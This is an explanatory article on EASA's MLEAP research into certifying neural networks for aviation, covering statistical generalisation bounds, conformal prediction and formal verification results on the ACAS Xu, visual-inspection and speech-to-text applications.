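# EASA's MLEAP Research on Generalisation, Robustness and Formal Verification of Neural Networks

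## What MLEAP was and what evidence it had to find

Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) was a research project on how to approve neural networks for use in aviation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the European Union, started the project to find out what evidence a company could use to show that such a program is safe enough to rely on. The network may fail on inputs that were not in its training examples, or change its answer after a slight disturbance to an input that it normally handles well.

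Airbus Protect, a safety and cybersecurity consultancy owned by Airbus, held the MLEAP contract. Its partners were the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public testing laboratory, and Numalis, a Montpellier company that sells software for verifying neural networks. According to EASA's fact sheet, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, the contract ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded the project, and the European Commission left EASA to manage the contract. The full results are in the MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which runs to more than 480 pages.

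### Why software assurance does not carry over

Aviation authorities already have a way to trust ordinary software. Engineers write down what the system must do and break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. Then they test the code against the small requirements and work back up to testing the whole system against the large ones. This process is called the V-cycle because its diagram is shaped like a V. Its strength is traceability, which means a reviewer can take a piece of code and find the requirement it implements.

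A trained network breaks the chain in the middle, because no engineer wrote the weights and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Often nobody could have written the detailed requirements either. "Find the dents in this photograph", for example, does not break down into rules about pixels, which is why people turn to training. The training examples serve as part of the specification, so if they leave out a case, the network may handle it wrongly. EASA (2026) made much the same point in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, adding that such systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context and to model updates. In *AI-Based Military Products and Identified Challenges Based on Use Cases Analysis*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space write that current regulations and standards do not cover the shift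 from rules to data at all.

EASA's response is learning assurance, the equivalent for trained models of the assurance process for conventional software. EASA keeps the V-cycle for the whole system, and existing software and hardware practice for the parts that run the model. Between these, it adds a W-shaped process for developing the model, roughly two Vs side by side. The first V runs from the model's requirements through data collection and training to verification of the trained model. In the second, engineers convert that model into the form that will run on the target hardware, which EASA calls the inference model, and verify the installed version. A separate step confirms that the developers used appropriate data sets and that the model reached the expected guarantees.

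These requirements set out what an applicant has to show at each step but leave open much of how to show it. MLEAP's brief was to find "concrete means of compliance", meaning methods and tools that an applicant could use. LNE led the task on data, Airbus Protect the task on generalisation, and Numalis the task on robustness and stability.

The other two tasks depend on the data task, because a bound or a test score can hardly be more reliable than the data behind it. EASA treats a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. The set is representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the real inputs. Guarantees about unseen data assume both properties. LNE's team drew on more than 80 references and tried a range of methods. Most of the tools were not built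 to measure completeness or representativeness, and the MLEAP Consortium concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need additional expert analysis.

### The three applications

The consortium tried its methods on three aviation tasks different enough that a method can succeed on one and be useless on another.

Speech-to-text for air traffic control (ATC-STT) transcribes controllers' radio instructions. The target is a word error rate of at most 10%, even with background noise, fast speech and accents, including French and Chinese ones. The word error rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Airbus supplied about 150 hours of recordings, and the consortium added public collections, most of them far smaller.

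Automated visual inspection (AVI) finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, to shorten the time an aircraft spends in maintenance. For training, the consortium had 3,659 images containing 1,225 dents, but only 28 images of lightning damage, containing 440 strikes. The consortium gives the target as 95% accuracy but also as 95% precision, and the slides that EASA (2024) and the consortium presented in July 2024 give about 90% in one place and more than 95% in another. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real damage. An inspector who worries about missed damage cares more about recall, the share of real damage that raises an alarm, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

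ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It advises the drone to turn left, turn right or not turn, using large lookup tables that engineers computed in advance. Neural networks can replace the tables and take far less memory. The design that MLEAP studied uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network then needs only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. The goal is to reproduce the tables completely. This problem is unusually well suited to verification because, unlike with photographs or radio calls, the right answer is known at every table entry, and the inputs are few and have a physical meaning.

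### What the objectives demand

EASA set out its requirements as numbered objectives in a guidance document, the Concept Paper on AI, whose Issue 2 appeared in March 2024. The letters LM stand for learning management and IMP for implementation. These are the ones that matter most for generalisation and robustness:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set requirements for robustness and stability, with metrics and acceptable levels |
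| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable guarantees of generalisation |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-12 | Verify and document the stability of the trained model |
| LM-13 | Verify and document the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | Verify the anticipated generalisation bounds on the test data |
| IMP-08 | Verify and document the stability of the inference model |

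MLEAP addressed the last of these only indirectly. The consortium lists IMP-08 when it compares definitions, but the implementation objective it names as a goal is IMP-06, the performance of the inference model on test data. It expected little effect on the implementation objectives in general, because none of its experiments used target hardware. Converting a model for that hardware can change its arithmetic, for example by rounding the weights, so evidence about the trained model does not automatically apply to the installed one.

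Generalisation, in the consortium's definition, is a model's capacity to keep an acceptable level of performance on inputs from the ODD that it did not see in training. Write $f$ for the trained model, $y$ for the correct output and $\ell$ for the size of an error. The generalisation gap is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

the average error over the whole ODD minus the average error on the $n$ samples at hand. A regulator wants to know the first term, and nobody can compute it directly when most of the possible inputs are missing from the data. LM-04 and LM-14 therefore lean on generalisation bounds, theorems that cap the gap with a stated probability.

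Stability has two meanings in EASA's usage. For a learning algorithm, it means that a small change to the training data does not change the resulting model much. The consortium compares the models by their performance, since training involves chance and two equally good networks may have quite different weights. Take two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that share more than $N$ samples, train a model on each with the algorithm $\mathcal{F}$, and measure the performance $P$ of both on the same test set $T$. The algorithm is stable if

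$$|D \cap D'| > N \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert P(\mathcal{F}(D), T) - P(\mathcal{F}(D'), T)\rVert < \varepsilon.$$

For this to express a small change, $N$ has to be close to the size of the sets themselves.

For a trained model, stability means that the output holds when a normal input varies a little. The formal criterion is that for an input $x$ and a distance $\delta$,

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

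If $x$ is a photograph in which the model finds a dent, every photograph $x'$ within $\delta$ of it must lead to the same finding. That suits a classifier, which picks from a list of answers. A model that outputs a continuous quantity will nearly always move a little, so for such models there is a sensitivity criterion, which only limits the movement:

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert < \varepsilon.$$

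Under LM-02 it falls to the applicant to set the acceptable levels, which here means choosing $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ and defending the choice.

Neither criterion depends on whether the model's answer is correct. A model that labelled every photograph "no damage" would be perfectly stable but worthless, and the consortium warns that local stability does not entail local performance. A classifier that gives more than one answer also cannot meet the stability criterion around every input of a continuous ODD, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between answers can be arbitrarily close together. The criterion makes sense in regions where the correct answer should stay the same, and the consortium recommends it for those.

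This is one reason why most properties engineers can verify today are local. A local property holds near one chosen sample, such as for all slightly brightened or blurred versions of one photograph, and guarantees nothing about a different photograph. A global property covers the whole input range. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state one by giving the valid ranges of distance, angle and speed and the advice that must follow. For images, it is hard even to define the set of all valid inputs, let alone prove something about it.

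For EASA, robustness concerns several kinds of adverse input. An edge case is within the ODD but rare in one parameter, such as a photograph at the dim end of the permitted lighting. A corner case is also within the ODD but rare in at least two parameters together, such as a photograph that is both dim and blurred. An outlier lies outside the ODD. A novelty fits the ODD as written but would fall outside it if whoever wrote it had thought of one more parameter, for example whether the fuselage is wet. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to fool the model.

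Other standards distinguish stability from robustness differently. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, define robustness in their main AI documents as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which covers both normal and adverse inputs. Their standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-1, describes a property that matches EASA's stability of a trained model but treats it as part of robustness. The consortium found no proper ISO/IEC definition for the stability of a learning algorithm. A supplier could therefore report good "robustness" in the ISO sense after testing only mild noise, and an EASA assessor would still have no evidence for LM-13.

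### The report's status, and EASA's rules since 2024

MLEAP's conclusions are not binding. According to the disclaimer at the start of the final report, the text expresses the opinion of the organisations that carried out the work, EASA takes no responsibility for those views, and nobody should rely on the text as a commitment by the agency. An applicant who follows the report's recommendations therefore has no promise of approval. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the announcement of the final report, reports that early findings nevertheless went into official guidance, in Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, and that the agency expected the rest to provide "crucial support" for its rulemaking on AI.

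On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first draft from that rulemaking, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

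In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. It also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. MLEAP dealt only with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer, so applying its findings to these additions would require further work.

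The numbers LM-04, LM-11 and so on belong to Issue 2, and the final text of the rules will determine what binds applicants in their place, but the underlying demands remain. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified a model's "generalisation and robustness properties". EASA also cites MLEAP there and calls the project's topics "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation".

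## Statistical guarantees for unseen data

The most direct way to find out how a trained network will do on new inputs is to set some data aside, keep it away from everyone who builds the model, and count the errors at the end. Statistics then limits how misleading that count can be. Suppose that each of $n$ test samples is an independent draw from the ODD, and that each error lies between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). The average error on the test samples then differs from the average over the whole ODD by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

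$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With that many samples, the two averages lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

EASA's final report gives an example with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which requires about 265 million samples. A second example, in a footnote, wrongly states that a margin of 0.01 with 90% probability requires nearly 50,000 samples. The formula gives about 15,000, and with 50,000 the probability would be 99.99%. The report also wrongly describes the need for data as growing exponentially. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of samples, and going from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies it by less than 1.8.

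The estimate of 265 million samples is also too high for a network that hardly ever fails. If a network makes no errors in testing, about 46,000 independent samples are enough to show with 99% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A network with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make no errors on 46,000 samples only about 1% of the time.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector for autonomous landing that may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that rate at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 independent trials without a failure. The test set has 3,488 images from nine flights. A separate team holds it, and no landing contributes images to both training and testing. If every image counted as an independent trial and the detector missed nothing, the test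 would support a failure rate of about 1.3 in 1,000 at the same confidence, more than ten times the target. Images from the same landing resemble each other, so the number of independent trials is much lower. Durand and colleagues instead estimate the failure probability from simulated cases.

MLEAP's own test sets are smaller still. The dent test set has 522 photographs, and scoring each one as right or wrong gives a margin of about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The lightning damage test set has 11 strikes, and the same formula gives a margin of 41 points.

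### Why bounds from training data depend on the model

The test-set formula has no term for the network, so a model with 310 million weights needs no more test data than one with 13,000. This works because the weights were fixed before anyone looked at the test samples. The formula does not hold for training data, because the training procedure chose the weights to fit those samples.

Choosing between even a few models weakens the guarantee. If engineers try $k$ networks on the same test set and keep the best, any of the $k$ results could be misleading, so the formula needs $\ln(2k/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(2/\delta)$. For six networks, this loosens the bound only slightly. Training, however, selects from every setting of the weights that the computer can represent. With 32 bits per weight, $p$ weights allow $2^{32p}$ settings, so $\ln k$ is about $22p$. For a network with 424,810 weights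 and 60,000 training images, the resulting limit on the gap is 8.9. The bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. For an ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 weights and 13 million training samples, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.11.

Most published bounds are attempts to improve on this count. According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), they usually depend on the complexity of the model, the number of samples and the probability $\delta$. The families of bounds that MLEAP compared differ mainly in their measure of complexity.

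Uniform convergence bounds hold for every model in a class at once, as the count above does. The classic measure of a class's complexity is the VC dimension, which for a neural network grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. MLEAP used a bound for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, that is calculated from the sizes of the weight matrices.

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far training moved the model from a starting guess. Compression bounds replace the network with a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs, and measure the complexity of the simpler one. Algorithm-stability bounds depend on how much the error on any sample could change if one training example were replaced. The margin bound in MLEAP's selection depends on the boundaries between a classifier's answers and how well retraining on part of the data could reconstruct them.

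The PAC-Bayes family gave the most informative results, and McAllester's bound is its plainest member. Write $R(\theta)$ for the average error over the ODD with weights $\theta$, and $\hat R(\theta)$ for the average error on the $N$ training samples. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[\hat R(\theta)] + \sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln N + 8}{2N-1}}.$$

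The analyst fixes the prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over the weights, before seeing the training data. The posterior $\rho$ is another distribution over the weights, for example one centred on the trained weights. The first term on the right is the average training error of networks drawn from $\rho$, and the square-root term is the limit on the gap.

The term $KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ inside the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If both are normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ for each weight, it equals the sum of the squared distances that the weights moved, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Because the sum includes every weight, the divergence tends to be large for large networks. Increasing $\sigma$ makes the divergence smaller, but the network then has to keep working when noise of that size disturbs its weights.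 The other terms matter little, together adding less than 0.02 to the gap with 60,000 samples and 95% confidence.

### The Fashion-MNIST trial

Before turning to aviation, the consortium tried the bounds on Fashion-MNIST, a public dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It built three convolutional networks and three fully connected ones, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next.

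The consortium evaluated the bounds twice. Before training, it used cautious assumptions for the guarantee in LM-04, for example that no layer's matrix norm exceeds 10. After training, it put the values from the trained networks into the formulas for the check against test data in LM-14.

The errors here are cross-entropy losses. The loss on one picture is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. The consortium wanted the average loss well below that. The gap it measured between training and test loss was at most 0.4. These are the bounds on the gap, at 95% confidence:

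| Network | Weights | McAllester, before training | McAllester, after training | Catoni, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 1,502,650 | 7 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 1,226,090 | 6 | 1.8 | 14.0 |
| Convolutional 3 | 8,312,914 | 17 | 2.9 | 27.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 567,434 | 4 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Fully connected 2 | 22,474,890 | 28 | 4.9 | 66.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3,644,634 | 11 | 2.4 | 20.3 |

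(Catoni's bound, which the final report spells "Cantoni", is another PAC-Bayes bound.)

The lowest McAllester value is three times the measured gap. Reducing the first convolutional network's value from 1.8 to 0.4 would require a KL term 20 times smaller, or a training set of 1.2 million images with the KL term unchanged.

The bounds didn't help much in choosing a network either. McAllester's values rise with the number of weights, so they favour the smallest network, the first fully connected one. But when the consortium tuned the networks and compared their losses on held-out data, the third design in each group looked best.

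Some of the other values contain little information about the networks. The stability bound was 11 for all six, before and after training, because the consortium assumed a stability of 0.2 for each, which gives 11 for any network. For the bound to reach 0.4, replacing one training example could change the loss by no more than about 0.00024, and nobody measured whether the networks met this limit.

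The consortium then designed a network to suit the bounds, with fewer filters, fewer fully connected layers and 424,810 weights in total. The text gives the reference network 8.3 million weights, but all the bounds listed for it match the first convolutional network, which has 1.5 million, so the reduction was by a factor of about 3.5, not 20. Catoni's bound after training fell from 14.4 to 0.8, and McAllester's from 1.8 to 1.3. Test accuracy fell from 91% to 89%, and test loss rose from 0.23 to 0.29.

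The 0.8 is the best PAC-Bayes result of the trial, and it is hard to rely on. Catoni's limit on the gap is

$$\frac{\lambda C^2}{8N} + \frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\lambda},$$

where $C$ is the largest possible loss and $\lambda$ is a number that the analyst picks. Whatever $\lambda$ is, this sum can't be smaller than $C\sqrt{(KL + \ln(1/\delta))/2N}$, which for $C = 1$ is almost exactly McAllester's limit. If McAllester's bound gives 1.3, Catoni's can't give 0.8 from the same prior and posterior unless the loss never exceeds about 0.6, and cross-entropy has no upper limit at all. The two calculations must have used different inputs.

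Even if the 0.8 figure is correct, it is a weak guarantee. Adding it to the training loss limits the average loss to about 1, which the consortium translates into an average probability of 37% for the correct class. By comparison, with 10,000 test pictures and 95% confidence, the test-set formula puts the smaller network's accuracy over all such pictures within 1.4 percentage points of the measured 89%. The margin would be 1.7 points if the engineers had also used the test pictures to choose among six networks.

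The formulas have other weaknesses as evidence for a regulator. The convolutional and compression bounds are stated only up to constants and logarithmic factors, so a number computed from them isn't a true upper limit. One of the stability bounds, which reached 0.54 for the smaller network, requires a loss that is convex in the weights, but the loss of a multi-layer network is not convex. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a predictor that draws its weights at random from $\rho$ or, as Vidot and colleagues describe it, a weighted vote of many models, but an aircraft would carry one network with fixed weights.

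All of the bounds and the test-set guarantee require data that represent the ODD and samples that are independent of each other. The consortium broke the independence condition when it added slightly rotated and shifted copies of the training pictures. Test loss fell until the training set reached 100,000 pictures, 40,000 of them copies, then rose as more copies brought the set up to a million. Using a million as $N$ in a bound would give a smaller limit on the generalisation gap even though performance had got worse.

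### The three aviation applications

The contrast between small and large networks is much starker in the aviation results. After training, the consortium obtained these limits on the gap:

| Application | Weights | Catoni | McAllester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVI (dents) | 7 million | 52 | 15 |
| ATC-STT | 310 million | 2,255 | 90 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 0.014 | 0.06 |

Before training, the two bounds were 2,250 and 28,372 for AVI, and 1.2 and 0.11 for ACAS Xu.

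The AVI and ATC-STT numbers are rough, because the consortium treated convolutional and transformer layers as if they were fully connected and used a loss for dents that has no fixed maximum. Greater precision would hardly matter, because lowering the McAllester bound from 15 to 0.1 with the KL term unchanged would take 22,500 times as much data, or roughly 66 million training photographs. The consortium estimates that tight bounds would need more than a billion samples.

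A vacuous bound also passes LM-14, because almost any test result falls within a limit of 90. Airbus's speech model did far worse on recordings from outside its own data set and still complied. The consortium concludes that the check is useful only if the bound is tight, a condition LM-14 does not state.

For ACAS Xu, the bounds are small enough to be informative because each network has about a thousand training samples per weight. McAllester's 0.06 is the safer figure to quote, for the same reason as in the clothing trial. Not every family of bounds did as well, and five of the nine bounds stayed above 1 on an ACAS Xu network that the consortium retrained. In the executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for "moderately sized networks" but are inconclusive for deep ones.

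ACAS Xu is also the application that least needs a generalisation bound. Engineers have the whole table, so they can run every entry through the network and compute the average error exactly. They can't look up the right answer between entries, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply there because the entries lie on a regular grid instead of being drawn at random from the airspace.

A small average error does not ensure the right advisory either. The network gives each possible advisory a cost, and the system picks the lowest. Two costs may differ by only 1%, so an error of 0.5% on each, in opposite directions, can change the choice. The consortium puts the critical error lower, at 0.2%. An average can also hide rare but serious errors. In most table entries the correct advice is to do nothing, so a network could handle those well, fail in a few close encounters, and still have a very low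 average error. In one simulated encounter, the network advised a sharp turn for a distant intruder where the table calls for a slight turn.

### Newer bounds for large networks

Since MLEAP finished in 2024, researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks much larger than any in the project, mostly by counting something smaller than the full set of weights.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives a generalisation bound for choosing a language model's prompt while its weights stay fixed. A prompt of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 contributes only about 1,100 to the complexity term, whereas a network's weights contribute millions. The space of prompts is still large enough to make a bound vacuous when data are scarce, so the paper uses a more informative prior.

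*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA2 hold for compressed or otherwise altered versions, not for the models people use. The paper aims to provide bounds for the trained model without altering it. That would matter in certification, where the evidence has to concern the model installed on the aircraft.

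*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features active inside a model, about ten thousand, instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound on the loss is 14.84 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, which has roughly two billion weights, it is 13.60 against 17.97. These are real improvements on bounds based on parameter count, but a loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 of 50,000 possible tokens. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous again.

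So a large network no longer implies a vacuous bound, and MLEAP's explanation based on parameter counts looks too pessimistic. Its practical conclusion still holds, because "non-vacuous" in this literature means only better than guessing, and proving that a dent detector beats guessing is far from proving that it is 95% accurate.

### Generalisation assurance

Because no single bound was good enough, the consortium proposes that applicants rely on "a bundle of clues", and calls the result generalisation assurance. The aviation precedent is CS 25.1309, the safety assessment rule for large aeroplanes. Under its guidance, engineers can accept that some uncertainty remains but must allow for it conservatively.

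The applicant would compare models using statistical tests, to avoid choosing one because of a chance difference, and would simulate the model under varied operating conditions. Training and validation loss curves would show whether the model had begun to memorise its examples. The applicant would also examine the distribution of the data and choose performance measures that suit the system's purpose. They would then have to use error analysis to explain the remaining 5% or 1% of mistakes well enough for domain experts to decide whether they are acceptable.

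This is sensible engineering, and a careful team would do much of it anyway. The consortium speaks only of "a kind of 'guarantee'". Its list includes no thresholds and no rule for combining the evidence, so two assessors could disagree about whether the evidence in the same file was enough.

Conformal prediction, one item on the list, turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The engineer scores the model's error on each of a set of calibration samples that were not used in training. The score could be one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With 999 samples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order. For a new input, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the threshold. A theorem guarantees that if the new input comes from the same distribution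 as the calibration samples, the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 95%.

The theorem holds for a network of any size, and most projects can collect 999 samples. A weak model still meets the guarantee, but its prediction sets are larger. If a weak classifier labelled patches of fuselage "dent" or "no dent", many of its sets would contain both labels, and an inspector would have to look at those patches. The consortium cites work by Zecchin and colleagues (2024) that links average set size to the model's generalisation error, so set sizes could also serve as evidence of generalisation.

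However, the 95% coverage is an average over all inputs. Coverage could be 99% in good light and 60% on wet fuselages at dusk, and the theorem would still hold if photographs of wet fuselages at dusk were rare. The consortium assessed conformal prediction only briefly and believes more work is needed to link it to generalisation guarantees.

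## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification can rule out a failure for every input in a defined set, even if the set is far too large to test. For example, if each pixel in a 50 by 50 patch can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the patch has $3^{2500}$ possible versions, a number with about 1,200 digits. One proof can cover them all, whereas a noise test covers only the disturbed inputs that somebody generated, and a generalisation bound limits only the model's average error.

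Aviation already accepts formal verification as evidence for ordinary software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how the tool Astrée checks avionics programs of up to a few million lines for arithmetic and memory errors, with very few false alarms. Tools for neural networks are much newer and mostly follow one of two approaches.

### Solvers

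Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The other steps in a simple network are multiplication and addition. Engineers can therefore write the whole network as a list of constraints and hand it to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. If the output of an $n$-layer network has to be positive for every input between $l$ and $u$, the constraints are

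$$l \le x_0 \le u, \qquad \hat{x}_{i+1} = W_{i+1}x_i + b_{i+1}, \qquad x_i = \max(0, \hat{x}_i), \qquad \hat{x}_n \le 0,$$

where $W$ and $b$ hold the weights and the ReLU constraint applies to the hidden layers. The last constraint is the opposite of the requirement. If the solver finds values that fit, they are a counterexample, a specific input on which the network fails. If it shows that no such values exist, the requirement holds for the whole range.

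The ReLU constraints make this expensive. One common encoding gives each ReLU a switch $s$ that is either 0 or 1. If $\hat{x}$ lies between $L$ and $U$, the encoding is

$$0 \le x \le U s, \qquad \hat{x} \le x \le \hat{x} - L(1-s).$$

This forces $x = \hat{x}$ when $s = 1$ and $x = 0$ when $s = 0$. Every switch doubles the number of combinations, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ of them. The solver can skip a switch if the input range already fixes the sign of $\hat{x}$. Urban and Miné report that one tool's running time depended more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the total number, which helps explain why small disturbances are much easier to verify than large ones.

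Better algorithms have made verification much faster. Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, needed several hours for the ACAS Xu properties and more than two days for one of them. A later tool, nnenum, verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop. It passes sets of inputs through the network and splits a set when a ReLU could be active for some of its inputs and inactive for others. Both methods are complete, meaning that with enough time they either prove a property or find a counterexample. However, their proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, without the rounding that occurs on a real computer.

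### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation avoids most of the case-splitting by accepting an approximate answer. The engineer first defines a region containing every input of interest, such as all versions of a photograph in which each pixel changes by at most 1. The tool passes this region through the network layer by layer, each time replacing it with a simple shape that contains every possible result. It then checks whether the whole output shape meets the requirement.

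For example, a network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. One of the two terms is always zero, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and lies between 0 and 1. The requirement might be that $y$ stays below 1.5.

The simplest shape is an interval, or a box when there are several variables. Each ReLU term lies in $[0, 1]$, so the tool adds the intervals and gets $[0, 2]$. This discards the fact that the two terms can't both be large at once, so the tool can't prove the requirement even though it is true.

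This method is sound because the output shape contains every output the network can produce, so a proof is never wrong. It is also incomplete, because a failed proof may mean that the network is unsafe or only that the shape was too loose. In this example, splitting the input range at zero makes the shape tight enough. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first term is 0 and the second is in $[0, 1]$, so $y$ is in $[0, 1]$. The same bound on $y$ holds for $x$ in $[0, 1]$, which proves the requirement. With thousands of pixels, though, splitting every input in half would produce too many pieces to check.

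A more precise shape can make splitting unnecessary. Zonotopes are symmetric shapes with slanted sides, so they can represent how a quantity depends on the input. A zonotope puts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ between $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ between $-x/2$ and $-x/2 + 1/2$. The $x$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $y$ in $[0, 1]$. But the zonotope still allows $y = 0$ at $x = 1$, so it isn't enough to prove that $y \ge x$. A polyhedron can also include the constraints $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \ge 0$, which add up to $y \ge x$.

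Every extra constraint takes time and memory in every layer. Boxes are fast but often too loose, polyhedra are tighter but computationally demanding, and zonotopes are a common compromise. According to Urban and Miné, incomplete methods generally need at most a few minutes for networks with thousands of neurons, while complete methods can need hours for networks with hundreds of neurons.

### Relevance and reachability

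Formal verification of neural networks usually targets stability under small changes to the input. It can also address relevance, which is how much each part of the input contributes to the output, for example which pixels led a detector to report a dent. Ordinary explanation tools estimate relevance for one input at a time. Numalis extended this to a whole region of inputs by calculating bounds on the gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each part of the input. An expert still has to judge whether the network relies on the right pixels, and the MLEAP Consortium accepts that experts may disagree.

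Reachability matters when a network's output changes its own next input. A collision-avoidance network gives advice, the drone turns, and the new positions of the two aircraft go back into the network. If $\mathcal{E}$ describes how the aircraft move, $S$ contains the starting situations and $Z$ the collisions, the requirement is

$$x_0 \in S, \quad x_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(x_t, f(x_t)) \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \notin Z \text{ for every } t.$$

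To check whether an encounter is safe, a tool can divide the possible situations into cells and find all the advice the network might give in each cell. It then works out every cell the aircraft could occupy one step later, and repeats the process. Each step adds some approximation, so long encounters are hard to prove safe.

### The MLEAP experiments

For most of its formal experiments, the consortium used Saimple, a commercial tool from Numalis that uses abstract interpretation. The user supplies a trained network, an input and a disturbance. For each output, Saimple calculates the lowest and highest values that the disturbance could produce. If the lowest score for one class is above the highest score for every other class, the classification is stable. Saimple also produces a relevance map over the input.

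The most detailed results come from ERAN, an academic tool that the consortium modified. The consortium used it to check whether a small convolutional classifier remained stable under every permitted disturbance. The classifier detects craters in 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images from the Rosetta space mission. The disturbances included changes to all pixels at once, streaks from gamma radiation and halos from lens reflections.

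| Disturbance | Largest change in pixel value | Images proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, zonotopes | 1 | 86% |
| All pixels, polytopes | 1 | 92% |
| All pixels, zonotopes | 2 | 5.5% |
| All pixels, polytopes | 2 | 12% |
| Radiation streak | 15 | 99.8% |
| Radiation streak | 115 | 85% |
| Radiation streak | 255 | 50% |
| Halo | 1 | 84% |
| Halo | 5 | 60% |
| Halo | 10 | 33% |

(Polytopes are bounded polyhedra. The first four rows cover 1,312 images. The percentages for streaks and halos imply 1,228.)

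Increasing the perturbation from 1 to 2 grey levels on all pixels makes most of the proofs fail. At 2 grey levels, the tool proved 157 images stable with polytopes and 72 with zonotopes, so at least 85 of the zonotope failures came from the zonotopes' looser approximation rather than from instability in the network. The consortium reports no search for counterexamples among the other 1,155 images, and their stability remains unknown.

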